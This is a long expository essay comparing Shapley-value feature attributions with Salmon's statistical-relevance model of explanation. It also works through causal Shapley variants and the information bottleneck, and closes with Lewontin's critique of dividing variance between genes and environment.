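Woodward and Ross doubt that it works in general, because rival causal claims may imply the same relevance relations and the same processes. Suppose the pool player chalks her cue before every careful shot and never before a careless one, and that her careful shots always give the cue ball the right momentum while her careless ones never do. Chalk and momentum are then equally relevant to sinking the eight ball, neither screens off the other, and the cue ball carries both to the collision. To find out which matters, somebody would have to wipe the chalk off before a careful shot or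 put some on before a careless one.

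## Are attributions statistical-relevance explanations?

Salmon's 1971 model and a Shapley attribution both start with a population and one of its members. We begin with how common an outcome is in the whole population, learn more facts about the member, and record how the probability changes. If a model outputs the correct probability of a yes-or-no outcome, an observational attribution uses the same probabilities as Salmon's model:

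| Salmon's model | Observational attribution |
|---|---|
| The reference class A | The background distribution |
| The prior probability of the outcome within A | The base value |
| Taking one more factor into account | Adding one more feature to the coalition |
| The factor changes the probability, so it is relevant | The feature's marginal contribution is not zero |
| Known factors screen off another factor | The other feature adds nothing to a coalition of the known ones |
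| The probability in the member's cell | The model's output |

Nobody appears to have published this comparison, but it follows from the definitions. The examples used to test it do too, except those that come from a named paper.

Negative attributions also fit Salmon's model, which requires only that the explaining facts change the probability of the outcome, as in his example of the biased pennies. A feature that lowers the output can therefore still belong in the explanation. Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, summarise the model as requiring the facts to raise the probability, which is stricter than Salmon's own requirement.

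The match is less exact when the outcome is a number, because v(S) is then an average, and a fact can be relevant to an outcome without changing its average. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features, X and Z, that vary independently between 0 and 1. The outcome follows a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. A model that predicts the mean uses only X, so Z gets no credit, although it determines how far the outcome is likely to fall from the prediction.

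To capture this, Watson and colleagues measure a coalition's worth by how much information it gives about the outcome. They prove that, under this measure, a feature adds nothing to a coalition, whatever values the features take, if and only if it is irrelevant to the outcome once we know the values of the coalition's features.

### One number in place of a partition

Salmon's explanation of Maria's quick recovery from strep lists the recovery rate in each cell of the partition. For an attribution, we also need the rate among treated patients, 80%, and the rate among patients with an ordinary strain, 65%. Averaging over the two orders in which the factors can be added gives +22.5 percentage points for the penicillin and +7.5 for the strain.

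These two numbers do not determine the rates they came from. Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of patients but different recovery rates:

| Penicillin | Strain | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Ordinary | 90% | 90% |
| Yes | Resistant | 40% | 52.5% |
| No | Ordinary | 40% | 45% |
| No | Resistant | 40% | 7.5% |

The overall rate is 60% at both hospitals, and Maria would get attributions of +22.5 and +7.5 at either. But at the first hospital penicillin does nothing for resistant strains, while at the second it adds 45 points whatever the strain. Salmon's partition has two cells at the first hospital and four at the second, so his explanation would show this difference, which a doctor would need to know when deciding whether to test for resistance before prescribing.

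We could recover all the rates by drawing a chart for each of the four kinds of patient. That works only because each chart ends at the rate for its kind of patient, so we wouldn't need the bars.

### Credit for irrelevant features

In the coin example, the model's output is x₁, so the homogeneous partition has two cells, one for x₁ = 1 and one for x₁ = 0. Salmon would leave x₂ out, because x₁ screens it off. But when the coins match 90% of the time and both show 1, x₂ gets an observational attribution of 0.2.

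The 0.2 comes entirely from the order in which x₂ joins first. A Shapley value gives that order half the weight, while Salmon's rule gives it none because a factor that makes no difference once we know the rest does not belong in the explanation. For the same reason, Shapley values would give a barometer credit in a model that predicts storms from the atmospheric pressure and the barometer reading. With the probabilities in Salmon's storm example, a fall in both raises the chance of a storm from 17% to 80%, and Shapley values attribute 14 of those 63 percentage points to the barometer.

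The problem remains if we measure worth as information. Before we see either coin, our uncertainty about the output is one bit. Watson and colleagues' measure of information gain assigns 0.73 of that bit to x₁ and 0.27 to x₂.

A screened-off feature can even get the largest share. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, show this for Shapley values that divide a model's overall accuracy rather than a single output. In their example, three independent causes affect both an outcome and a by-product, and the by-product has no influence on the outcome. Once the causes are known, the by-product adds no information about the outcome. But when they divided the share of variance explained by a linear regression, the by-product got 0.255 and each cause only 0.165. The by-product carries some information about all three causes,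 so adding it to any coalition that lacks one of them improves the prediction.

A feature's separate marginal contributions are more informative than their average. Ma and Tourani prove that, if every independence in the data reflects the causal graph, a single zero among these contributions shows that the feature is neither a direct cause nor a direct effect of the outcome. They observe that adding the contributions together loses this information.

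Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, reach a similar conclusion using significance tests. They test whether adding a feature to a coalition changes the distribution of a model's outputs, which lie between 0 and 1. In the test's simplest form, with many random draws, the expected p-value is at most 1 minus the marginal contribution. This bound guarantees an expected p-value below 0.05 only when the marginal contribution exceeds 0.95. A smaller positive contribution, such as the 0.4 that x₂ adds when it joins first, does not determine whether the result is significant.

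The threshold for a whole attribution is 0.975, almost the full range of the output. A user who wants to know whether a feature is relevant given certain others would do better to run the test for that coalition than to look at the feature's bar.

### Identical features and deterministic models

If the two coins always match, x₁ and x₂ divide the cases into the same two cells. Neither coin screens off the other, and statistical relevance gives us no reason to mention one rather than the other. The equal observational attributions reflect this, but they cannot show that the model uses only x₁.

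A further problem is that most models are deterministic, so once we know every feature, the probability of the output is 1. Teneggi and colleagues note that nothing random remains in their own test when the coalition contains every feature.

For the first lender, the homogeneous partition has one cell for each of the four scores. We can say that an applicant scored 90 because they belong to the cell whose members all score 90, but this is trivial. Describing the cell as "people with a job and low debts" is more useful, but it simply states the model's rule. For a large neural network, an exact description of the cell could be as complicated as the network itself.

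The probabilities behind an attribution therefore come from hiding some of the features, not from chance in the model. They describe what someone would expect if they knew only the remaining features. Salmon's argument for explaining improbable outcomes concerned cases, such as radioactive decay, in which no further fact could distinguish the two results. It does not carry over to attributions, because the hidden features always distinguish the results.

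Salmon's model had a similar difficulty outside computing. Woodward and Ross note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that philosophers applied it to both radioactive decay and juvenile delinquency, although standard causal models of delinquency use deterministic equations with an error term for omitted factors. They question whether one account of explanation should cover both.

We can still ask for a statistical explanation of the outcome in the world, since two applicants with identical forms may differ in whether they repay, and two patients in Maria's cell may differ in whether they recover. But then the model only supplies probabilities, and the explanation depends on whether they are right.

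### Do interventional attributions escape?

Interventional attributions assign zero to x₂, however closely the coins match. They distinguish the coins even when statistical relevance cannot, because they use the model's outputs for edited inputs in which the coins differ. Salmon reasoned similarly in 1971, when he imagined an experiment to show that the spoiled food, not the cancelled performance, had made the actors ill.

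But the numbers may then no longer describe relevance in any population. The earlier model, for example, multiplies two features that are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. When both are 1, the interventional value function is 0.5 with no feature present, 0.5 with only one present, and 1 with both.

These values could not all be rates at which the output is 1 in a single population. If half of all cases have two 1s, and only half of the cases with x₁ = 1 do, then x₁ must be 1 in every case. By the same reasoning, x₂ must be 1 in every case, so all cases would have two 1s, which contradicts the assumption that only half do. Salmon's probabilities all come from one reference class, so these values cannot be probabilities of that kind. They are results of experiments on the model, some of them with inputs that never occur.

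Interventional attributions also fail on the example Salmon used to challenge Hempel. Suppose a model predicts whether people will become pregnant within a year. Half the people are men, and half of each sex take birth control pills. The model predicts a 40% chance for women who do not take the pills, 4% for women who do, and 0% for men, so the average prediction is 11%.

For John Jones, who takes the pills, the value function is:

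| Features present | Predicted chance of pregnancy |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Takes the pills | 2% |
| Man | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

Jones's sex gets −6.5 points and his pills get −4.5. Sex and pill-taking are independent here, so the observational attributions are the same. In Salmon's model, Jones belongs to the cell of men, and pill-taking divides only the women into further cells.

The null player axiom does not force the pills' attribution to zero, because taking them changes the expected prediction when we do not know that Jones is a man. We can get the right answer by using only men as the background, which makes the base value and both attributions zero. But to choose that background, we must already know that the pills are irrelevant for men, which is the kind of fact we wanted the explanation to reveal.

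### Räz on statistical relevance and deep networks

Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, applies Salmon's model more directly to neural networks, without using Shapley values. Räz proves that homogeneous partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics. A statistic is anything we calculate from data. It is sufficient for an outcome if, once we know it, the rest of the data add no information about that outcome. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it keeps only the distinctions that sufficiency requires.

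In the first hospital, whether a patient took penicillin is not sufficient, because the strain still matters for treated patients. Penicillin and strain together are sufficient but not minimal, because they distinguish four groups, three of which have the same recovery rate. The minimal sufficient statistic is whether the patient took penicillin for an ordinary strain. Its two values correspond to Salmon's two cells. His rule that no relevant factor may split a cell ensures sufficiency, and his rule that all cells must have different probabilities ensures minimality.

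Räz connects this result to neural networks through the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999. It looks for a summary T of an input X that is as brief as possible but still predicts an outcome Y, by minimising

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable gives us about another, and β sets how much prediction matters relative to brevity. The method generalises minimal sufficient statistics by allowing the summary to lose some useful information so that it can be shorter.

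Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 understanding a deep network's hidden layers as summaries of this kind. If training pushes the layers towards the best trade-off, it pushes them towards something like Salmon's partitions. Räz calls the resulting kind of explanation "general, mathematical, and subcausal". "Subcausal" suits a model that uses only relevance relations, since these do not determine what causes what.

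The weakest claim is the one about training. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks first learn to predict the outcome and then, in a longer phase, discard information about the input. Other researchers did not always find this compression phase. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Saxe and colleagues found none in networks that used ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero. Gabrié and colleagues later found that such networks can compress when the input includes information irrelevant to the task.

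The measurements are also a problem. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) argues that in a deterministic network the mutual information between the input and a layer is generally infinite, so it cannot fall during training. Researchers got finite figures by sorting a layer's values into bins. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reviews work that traced the apparent compression to clustering, in which a layer gives similar values to inputs with the same label. Clustering resembles sorting cases into cells, but it is not what the theory was meant to measure.

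Even where compression occurs, it is not reliably associated with better predictions. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) reports strong correlations between compression and accuracy on new data, but some are positive and others negative, depending partly on the network's design and the dataset.

Some researchers are trying to repair or extend information bottleneck theory. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates it in terms of synergy, the extra predictive power that inputs have when considered together, and finds clear compression in many cases where the standard theory fails. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the idea of compression to the training of large language models. But finding compression under a new definition would not show that networks approach minimal sufficient statistics in the original sense.

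None of this affects Räz's proof that the two concepts are equivalent. But if networks do learn homogeneous partitions, that would be a reason to find out which inputs a network groups together, as in Salmon's cells. It would not support Shapley attributions, which give each feature a share of the output.

### Other comparisons with the philosophy of explanation

*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) finds that explainable AI and philosophical theories of explanation both moved from deduction to statistics. MYCIN, an early medical program, applied explicit rules, so it could justify its advice by citing the rules it had used, much as Hempel's explanations cite laws. Most modern models have no such rules, and many methods for explaining them instead provide summary statistics about their features.

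Mattioli and colleagues discuss both Salmon's model and SHAP but do not claim that SHAP applies the model. The historical parallel is reasonable at this general level, but two statistical methods can still differ on which facts matter, as these two do in the case of Jones's pills.

Other philosophers have applied different theories of explanation. Erasmus and colleagues argued in 2021 that four accounts of explanation apply to neural networks as they would to any natural phenomenon. The four include Hempel's two accounts and Salmon's causal-mechanical model, but not the statistical-relevance model. Páez rejects their argument in *Axe the X in XAI*. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* notes a strong tendency to borrow accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science, although philosophers developed most of them for concrete phenomena.

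*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) makes a more modest comparison, treating an explanation algorithm as a statistic of a function, which reduces a complicated function to a simpler object, such as a list of numbers. Such a summary explains something only if it makes an intuitive concept precise. A single observational marginal contribution does this for relevance, because it measures how much learning one fact changes the expected output when we already know certain others. The average over all coalitions is harder to match to a concept of relevance, since it can credit a feature that the others screen off.

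### What Salmon's retreat implies

Salmon gave up his 1971 statistical-relevance account because relevance relations cannot determine causes. This need not be a problem for someone who asks why a model gave its output. Interventional attributions use the results of editing the model's inputs, so they contain causal information that Salmon's account lacked.

We can check these attributions against Salmon's later view that explanation requires both relevance and a connecting causal process. In the coin example, x₂ is relevant to the output across the population, but no process in the model connects them, so its observational credit of 0.2 does not explain the output. In Jones's case, the model may well process the entry about the pills, but the entry makes no difference to the prediction for a man, so his pills should not get 4.5 points under any value function.

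Salmon's retreat matters more when we ask about outcomes in the world. He still used relevance relations as evidence for causes, and a scientist can similarly use observational attributions to choose factors for further study. But the largest attribution may belong to a by-product, as in Ma and Tourani's example, and we cannot determine the direction of causation even from exact attributions.

Suppose the second lender now uses a model that predicts repayment from savings alone. The model predicts 90 for a homeowner with savings, 20 points above average. The observational attributions are +14 for the savings and +6 for the home, and the interventional ones are +20 and 0. Both pairs stay the same whether savings lead people to buy homes or owning a home leads people to save. Yet giving everyone a home would raise repayment only in the second case. A value function would have to depend on the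 direction of causation to show that difference.

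## From the model to the world: Shapley values that use a causal graph

A causal graph can supply the direction of causation. Several methods combine one with the Shapley value, some to explain a model's output and others to explain the outcome in the world. All of them address the problem that a feature can predict an outcome very well without causing it.

### Credit without causation

The most familiar reason is confounding, where a common cause affects both the feature and the outcome. In the second lender's original story, savings affect both home ownership and repayment.

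A proxy is a feature that stands in for a cause missing from the model's inputs. Suppose a model predicts storms from a barometer reading alone. With the probabilities in Salmon's example, a drop in the reading raises the predicted chance of a storm from 17% to 45%, and all 28 percentage points are attributed to the barometer. That attribution is correct for the model, but changing the reading would not change the actual chance of a storm.

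Colliders cause a less obvious problem. A collider is a variable that two others both affect, and those two can become associated once we know its value, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where C is the carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is random noise. In their example 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they ate. But a big breakfast can account for a high reading, which leaves less reason to suspect diabetes.

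We can calculate from their distributions that a glucose reading of 129 on its own leaves the chance of diabetes at 15%. If we also learn that the patient ate only 20 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast, the chance rises to 99%. If the patient ate 100 grams, it falls almost to zero. For a model that outputs these probabilities, the light eater's observational attributions are +42 points each for glucose and breakfast. The heavy eater's are −7.5 points each, so the charts seem to show that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

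Breakfast is a suppressor variable here, meaning that it improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Interventional attributions give it credit because the model uses it, but that credit does not measure breakfast's effect on health.

Observational Shapley values can have the wrong sign even for a real cause. In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) modelled survival using health measurements from 9,932 people and explained a 40-year-old's predicted risk by comparison with a 35-year-old's. Age got an observational attribution of −0.26, which wrongly implies that ageing is protective, since the risk of early death rises with age in the same data. The value is still a sensible inference from the evidence, because the person's magnesium level had pointed to somebody older than 40 and learning the true age therefore lowered the predicted risk.

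### The same data with different graphs

Heskes and colleagues define the causal value function as

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right]$$

The do-operator here sets the real features, which changes whatever they affect but leaves their causes alone.

In the coin example, the model outputs x₁, both coins show 1, and the coins match 90% of the time. Somebody may be placing the first coin to match the second, the second to match the first, or both to match a hidden third coin. All three arrangements can produce the same data, and the model is the same in each.

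If the second coin determines the first, turning the second to 1 also affects the first, so the second coin gets 0.2, as it does with the observational value function. In the other two arrangements, turning the second coin doesn't affect the first, so the second coin gets 0.

The method also gives different attributions in the two stories about the lender whose model uses only savings. If owning a home leads people to save, a homeowner with savings gets the observational attributions, +14 for the savings and +6 for the home. If savings lead people to buy homes, the homeowner gets the interventional ones, +20 and 0.

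Heskes and colleagues split each attribution into a direct and an indirect part. When a feature joins, we first set its value in the model's input without changing the distribution of the absent features. The resulting change in the expected output is the direct part. We then update that distribution to reflect the intervention, and any further change in the expected output is the indirect part. If the second coin determines the first, the second coin's 0.2 is entirely indirect and the first coin's 0.3 is entirely direct.

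Heskes and colleagues applied causal Shapley values to bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., assuming that the season affects the weather. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Causal attributions gave credit to the season as well as the temperature, so they explained the two days differently, which interventional attributions did not. Heskes and colleagues did not test whether users find such explanations more natural, but they call for such a test.

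### Letting causes join first

*Asymmetric Shapley values*, by Frye, Rowat and Feige, instead keeps the observational value function and changes the orders in which the features join. Its "distal" version averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects, which favours root causes. Its "proximate" version puts effects first, which favours immediate causes. Neither version needs a complete graph, since a user who knows only that age comes before education can impose that one constraint.

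The table gives the attributions of the first and second coins, in that order, under each arrangement. The asymmetric values are the distal ones.

| Method | Second coin causes first | First coin causes second | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Interventional | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Causal | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
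| Asymmetric | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.2 |

The last entry shows a weakness that Heskes and colleagues point out. When the coins have a hidden common cause, neither has to join first, so the asymmetric method gives the same attributions as the observational one and credits a coin that has no effect. Combining the restricted orders with the causal value function fixes this, giving 0.5 and 0.

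Restricting the orders can also change the attributions when there is no causal link between the features. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent coins shows 1. When the output is 1, each coin gets 0.25. If we require the first coin to come before the second, the first gets 0 and the second gets 0.5. Causal attributions stay at 0.25 each.

The asymmetric method is most useful when the order is hard to dispute. Frye, Rowat and Feige trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to join before the other eight features, such as marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small share of the model's accuracy under ordinary observational attributions, but the largest share of any feature under the asymmetric ones, about 3 percentage points. Sex predicts several of the later features,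 and in the ordinary calculation those features often join first and receive the credit. The result still measures prediction, and we can read it as the effect of sex on the model's output only if we assume that no hidden factor connects sex with the later features.

They also use the method to look for discrimination. In a college admissions example, gender may affect which department people apply to, and some departments are harder to get into. If we consider this route from gender to admission fair, we can let the department join before gender. Any credit left for gender then measures its influence on the model through routes we have not approved. Somebody has to decide which routes are fair, and the method makes that value judgement explicit.

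### Crediting the arrows

Wang and colleagues think all these methods lose information by crediting features. In an example they adapt from Pearl, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, which both make the pavement wet. A model predicts whether the pavement is slippery from the sprinkler and the wetness. Interventional attributions give the season no credit. Asymmetric ones give it all the credit, although switching off the sprinkler would change the prediction. Causal ones divide the credit between the season and the features it affects, so a feature can lose credit just because somebody added its effects to the graph.

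Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows instead. When an arrow is removed, the variable at its end keeps using the background value of the variable at its start. The method restores the arrows in many orders, always following a change through to the output before starting on another branch, and averages the resulting changes in the output. The total credit on the arrows into a variable equals the total credit on the arrows out of it.

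So if the second coin causes the first, the arrow from the first coin to the output carries the full 0.5. The arrow from the second coin to the first carries 0.45 of that same 0.5 if we treat whether the coins match as a separate cause, which gets the other 0.05. We no longer have to divide the credit between the two coins, because their arrows belong to different stages of one process.

In the survival data, interventional attributions gave age +0.10. When Wang and colleagues added up the credit on the arrows leaving age, they got +0.16. The total was higher partly because age also acts through blood pressure. They report that Shapley Flow made no errors on linear models, while every other method they tested got the direct effects, the indirect effects or both wrong. This usefully checks that Shapley Flow works as intended, but the other methods were not designed to measure both kinds of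 effect.

However, Shapley Flow needs the complete causal graph. A chart of arrows is also harder to read than a bar chart, and Wang and colleagues show only the ten largest arrows for the survival model.

### Explaining the real outcome

Causal attributions can still explain a model that is wrong about causes. The second lender's first model uses only home ownership, so even the causal value function gives ownership +12, although owning a home has no effect on repayment in the original story.

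Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replace the model's output with the real outcome Y:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right]$$

They call the results do-Shapley values. Ownership gets 0 under this method. Their main example, based on the same scenario as Dillon and colleagues' simulated subscription service, is a company that wants to know what makes customers stay. The company can't test customers by editing inputs and rerunning a program, so it has to infer the effects of interventions from its records and a causal graph.

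This is not always possible. An effect is identifiable if the graph and unlimited data of the kind we have would determine it. If the lender has no data on savings and the graph allows owning a home to affect repayment, that effect is not identifiable.

A do-Shapley calculation involves an effect for every coalition, and checking whether each one is identifiable would be slow. Jung and colleagues found a condition on the graph that is quick to check and guarantees that every effect is identifiable. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) proved that the whole set of attributions is identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each feature on its own is identifiable. For 20 features, that means 20 checks instead of about a million.

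A causal graph can also reduce the number of effects to calculate. If one feature affects the outcome only through another, setting both has the same effect as setting the later one alone. In a chain of 20 features, each affecting only the next and the last affecting the outcome, the roughly one million coalitions therefore have only 21 different values. Witter and colleagues' method searches the graph for coalitions that cannot be simplified this way, calculates one value for each, and combines these values into exact attributions. It does not reduce the number of calculations if every feature affects the outcome directly. In graphs they learned from 156 real datasets, the number of distinct values was often far below the maximum.

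In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) estimate each coalition's value by simulating the intervention in a single trained causal model of all the variables. Earlier work needed a separate formula for each coalition. In their example, age affects education, both affect seniority, and all three affect salary. Simulating an intervention that gives a person a degree changes their seniority but not their age. With an observational value function, the degree would also change the estimate of their age, while an interventional one would leave out the effect on seniority.

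In simulations with known answers, the estimates generally improved as the causal model fitted the data better. But Parafita and colleagues gave every model the correct graph, so the simulations do not show how a wrong graph would affect the results.

Do-Shapley values also don't fully explain an individual case. Suppose an employee earns £3,000 more than the average for people of the same age, education and seniority. The attributions add up to the difference between that group's average and the overall average, which leaves the £3,000 unexplained. Parafita and colleagues prove that if random factors simply add to the salary, and no hidden cause affects both the salary and the features, those random factors should get the £3,000 as their own attribution. The attributions then add up to the full difference between the employee's salary and the overall average, but we still don't know why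 the employee earns the extra £3,000.

### Useful evidence that is not a cause

In the diabetes example, the do-Shapley value of the glucose reading is zero. Neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes, so intervening on them leaves the chance of diabetes at 15%. This is correct as an account of causes, but useless to a doctor who wants to know which measurements are informative.

Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley values, short for "causal context", for that purpose. They observe the feature whose importance they want to measure, but intervene on the features already in the coalition. The marginal contribution of feature j becomes

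$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid X_j,\ do(S)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(S)\right]$$

When breakfast joins after glucose, we have set the glucose reading from outside, so it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes. We then learn nothing about diabetes from breakfast, so breakfast gets 0. When glucose joins after breakfast, we know what the patient ate and can allow for it in the reading. The light eater therefore gets +42 points for glucose and 0 for breakfast.

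These add up to only half of the 84-point rise from 15% to 99%. Martin and Haufe accept that cc-Shapley values need not add up to the total. The efficiency axiom no longer applies because no single game produces these values. A feature's contribution depends on which feature we are observing as well as on the coalition.

cc-Shapley values also do not show what causes what. In the coin example, the second coin gets 0.2 under all three arrangements, because seeing it gives information about the output whether or not it has any effect. The first coin gets 0.3 if the second determines it and 0.5 in the other two arrangements, where the attributions add up to 0.7, more than the 0.5 available.

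Martin and Haufe also simulated patients whose body mass index raised their risk of diabetes, and whose blood sugar depended on both. Observational attributions made a high index look protective, because it is an alternative to diabetes as an explanation for a given blood sugar level. The cc-Shapley values correctly showed a high index as a risk factor.

Martin and Haufe's test on real data is harder to judge. They predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from the levels of seven others. High levels of one of these, PKC, were slightly associated with high PKA. PKC's observational attributions were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. The published causal graph contains colliders between the two proteins, which could explain the difference. But agreement with the simple association is weak evidence that an attribution is correct, since Martin and Haufe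 themselves argue that looking at features one at a time is not enough.

They are right about that, although their example does not show it. The example multiplies two independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. They say that neither flip is informative on its own, but seeing one 1 raises the expected product from a quarter to a half. A model that checks whether exactly one coin shows 1 would have been a valid example.

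### Where the graph comes from

People usually build a causal graph from knowledge of the subject, experiments, or an algorithm that searches the data. Wang and colleagues drew their graph for the survival data by hand and call it an oversimplification. Heskes and colleagues require the user only to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and say whether the correlations within each group come from a hidden common cause or from the features affecting one another.

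The shapr package accepts this information as two settings. Olsen's *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, in the package's guide, explains what happens if we put every feature in one group. The causal attributions are the same as the interventional ones if we assume that hidden common causes produce all the correlations, and the same as the observational ones if we assume that the features all affect one another. Anyone who reads attributions computed without a graph as effects in the world is therefore still making causal assumptions, but without stating them.

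Search algorithms can't always identify a single graph, because different graphs can fit the same data equally well. Witter and colleagues used an algorithm that returns a set of such graphs, and then picked one by a further rule. In the coin example, that choice would decide whether the second coin got 0.2 or 0. The choice would matter to anyone who acted on the attributions, though it did not matter for their experiments, which treated the chosen graphs as true to test the speed and accuracy of the calculations. Some methods can find the direction of an arrow with extra assumptions. In simulations, Martin and Haufe used one that requires linear effects and non-normal noise.

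Users can't tell from the attributions alone that a graph is wrong, because the attributions still add up correctly. For example, if a hidden third coin controls the other two but we draw an arrow from the second to the first, the causal method gives the second coin 0.2 and the asymmetric method gives it 0.4, when it should get 0. Parafita and colleagues say that their method is sensitive to such mistakes, and Witter and colleagues leave the question to future work. A cautious user could calculate the attributions under each plausible graph and report all of them, to show whether a feature's credit depends on an arrow that nobody can justify.

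### Shares and effects

Suppose we have the right graph, and owning a home leads people to save. Giving everyone a home would then raise the repayment rate by 12 points, from 70% to 82%. But home ownership gets an attribution of only +6, because in half of the orders savings are added first and home ownership then adds nothing. Giving everyone savings would raise the rate by 20 points, but savings get an attribution of +14.

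The two effects add up to 32 points, but a homeowner with savings is only 20 points more likely than average to repay. The home's 12-point effect works through savings, so adding the two effects counts it twice. The two features' Shapley values must add up to 20 points, and each is 6 points less than that feature's effect.

Jung and colleagues show that do-Shapley values are the best additive approximation, in a certain weighted sense, to the effects of setting every possible group of features. Here the approximation is exact for the pair and 6 points too low for each feature alone, an error of half the true effect in the home's case.

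A causal value function therefore makes the numbers that go into the average meaningful, but the average still divides credit among the features. Somebody deciding whether to pay for homes needs the 12, the home's marginal contribution when it joins first. The software calculates this number, or something close to it, before averaging. If the causes also interact, even that number depends on which other features we have set, and there may be no single effect to report.

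## Lewontin and Sober on dividing an effect among its causes

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 paper, is about interacting causes. Geneticists at the time were estimating the heritability of human traits, roughly the proportion of a population's variation that is associated with genetic differences. Some people took high heritability to mean that changing the environment would have little effect. Lewontin replied that a simple change in the environment can completely change a trait even if its heritability is 100%. Otherwise, inherited disorders of metabolism would be untreatable. He traced the mistake to the way scientists divide variation among its causes.

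### Bricks, mortar and height

Lewontin thought it absurd to say how many inches of a man's height he owes to his genes and how many to his environment. He compared the problem to dividing credit for a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes of mortar and brick.

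The first lender's model combines the two kinds of case. We can count the points that a job or low debts would each add alone, as we can count bricks. The other 40 points require both a job and low debts, as a wall requires both bricks and mortar.

Scientists usually get round the problem by asking about variation. They ask how much of a person's deviation from the average height goes with having an unusual genotype, and how much with having an unusual environment. The standard equation is

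$$Y - \mu = (G - \mu) + (E - \mu) + GE + e$$

Here Y is the person's height, μ is the population's average, G is the average among people with the same genotype, and E is the average among people in the same environment. People with that genotype in that environment deviate from μ by some average amount, and GE, the interaction, is the part of that amount that the first two terms do not account for. The last term, e, covers everything else, such as measurement error. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) uses this equation to divide a population's total variance among genes, environment and their interaction.

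An invented example shows what the equation does. Two strains of a plant grow to these heights, in centimetres:

| | Cool field | Hot field |
|---|---|---|
| Strain A | 50 | 70 |
| Strain B | 50 | 30 |

Suppose there is no other variation, so e is zero, and that both strains are equally likely to grow in a hot field. We want to analyse the height of a strain A plant in a hot field, which is 70 cm. The result depends on the other plants:

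| Population | Strain | Field | Interaction | Total deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half strain A, 10% in hot fields | +2 | 0 | +18 | +20 |
| Half strain A, half in hot fields | +10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| 90% strain A, half in hot fields | +2 | +8 | +2 | +12 |

One of Lewontin's two criticisms of the equation is that it is a tautology. Every term is a height or a difference between heights, and the last two terms are whatever the others leave over, so the two sides are equal for any data. The equation includes no measurement of the environment. A small environmental term could mean that the fields have similar temperatures, that the plants do not respond to temperature, or that their responses cancel out. They cancel out when half the plants are strain A, and the environmental term is then zero even though heat changes the height of every plant by 20 cm.

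His other criticism is that the analysis is local, meaning it holds only for one population at one time. The three rows describe the same plant in the same field, and only its neighbours differ.

### The norm of reaction

Lewontin thought the real object of study was the table of heights for each combination of strain and field, which biologists call a norm of reaction. The table stays the same when the mix of plants changes, and a farmer can use it to predict how tall strain B will grow in a hot field, which the division of variance doesn't allow.

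We cannot even use the variance figures to predict what happens to the variance when we remove one of its sources. In the population with 10% of plants in hot fields, the variance is 40. If we move every plant to a hot field, the environment no longer varies, but the variance rises to 400 because the strains now differ by 40 cm everywhere. If we move every plant to a cool field, the variance falls to zero. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had described genetic variance as the variation that would remain if the environment were constant. Lewontin objected that the amount remaining depends on which constant environment we choose.

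The equation also does not distinguish between causal routes. Genes affect skin colour, and if employers discriminate by skin colour, genes thereby affect income. The result of the analysis would simply be that economic success is heritable.

The one exception is when the effects are additive, as they would be if heat added 20 cm to both strains and strain A were 10 cm taller in every field. The difference between the strains would then be 10 cm in any population, and the analysis would correctly describe how each cause works.

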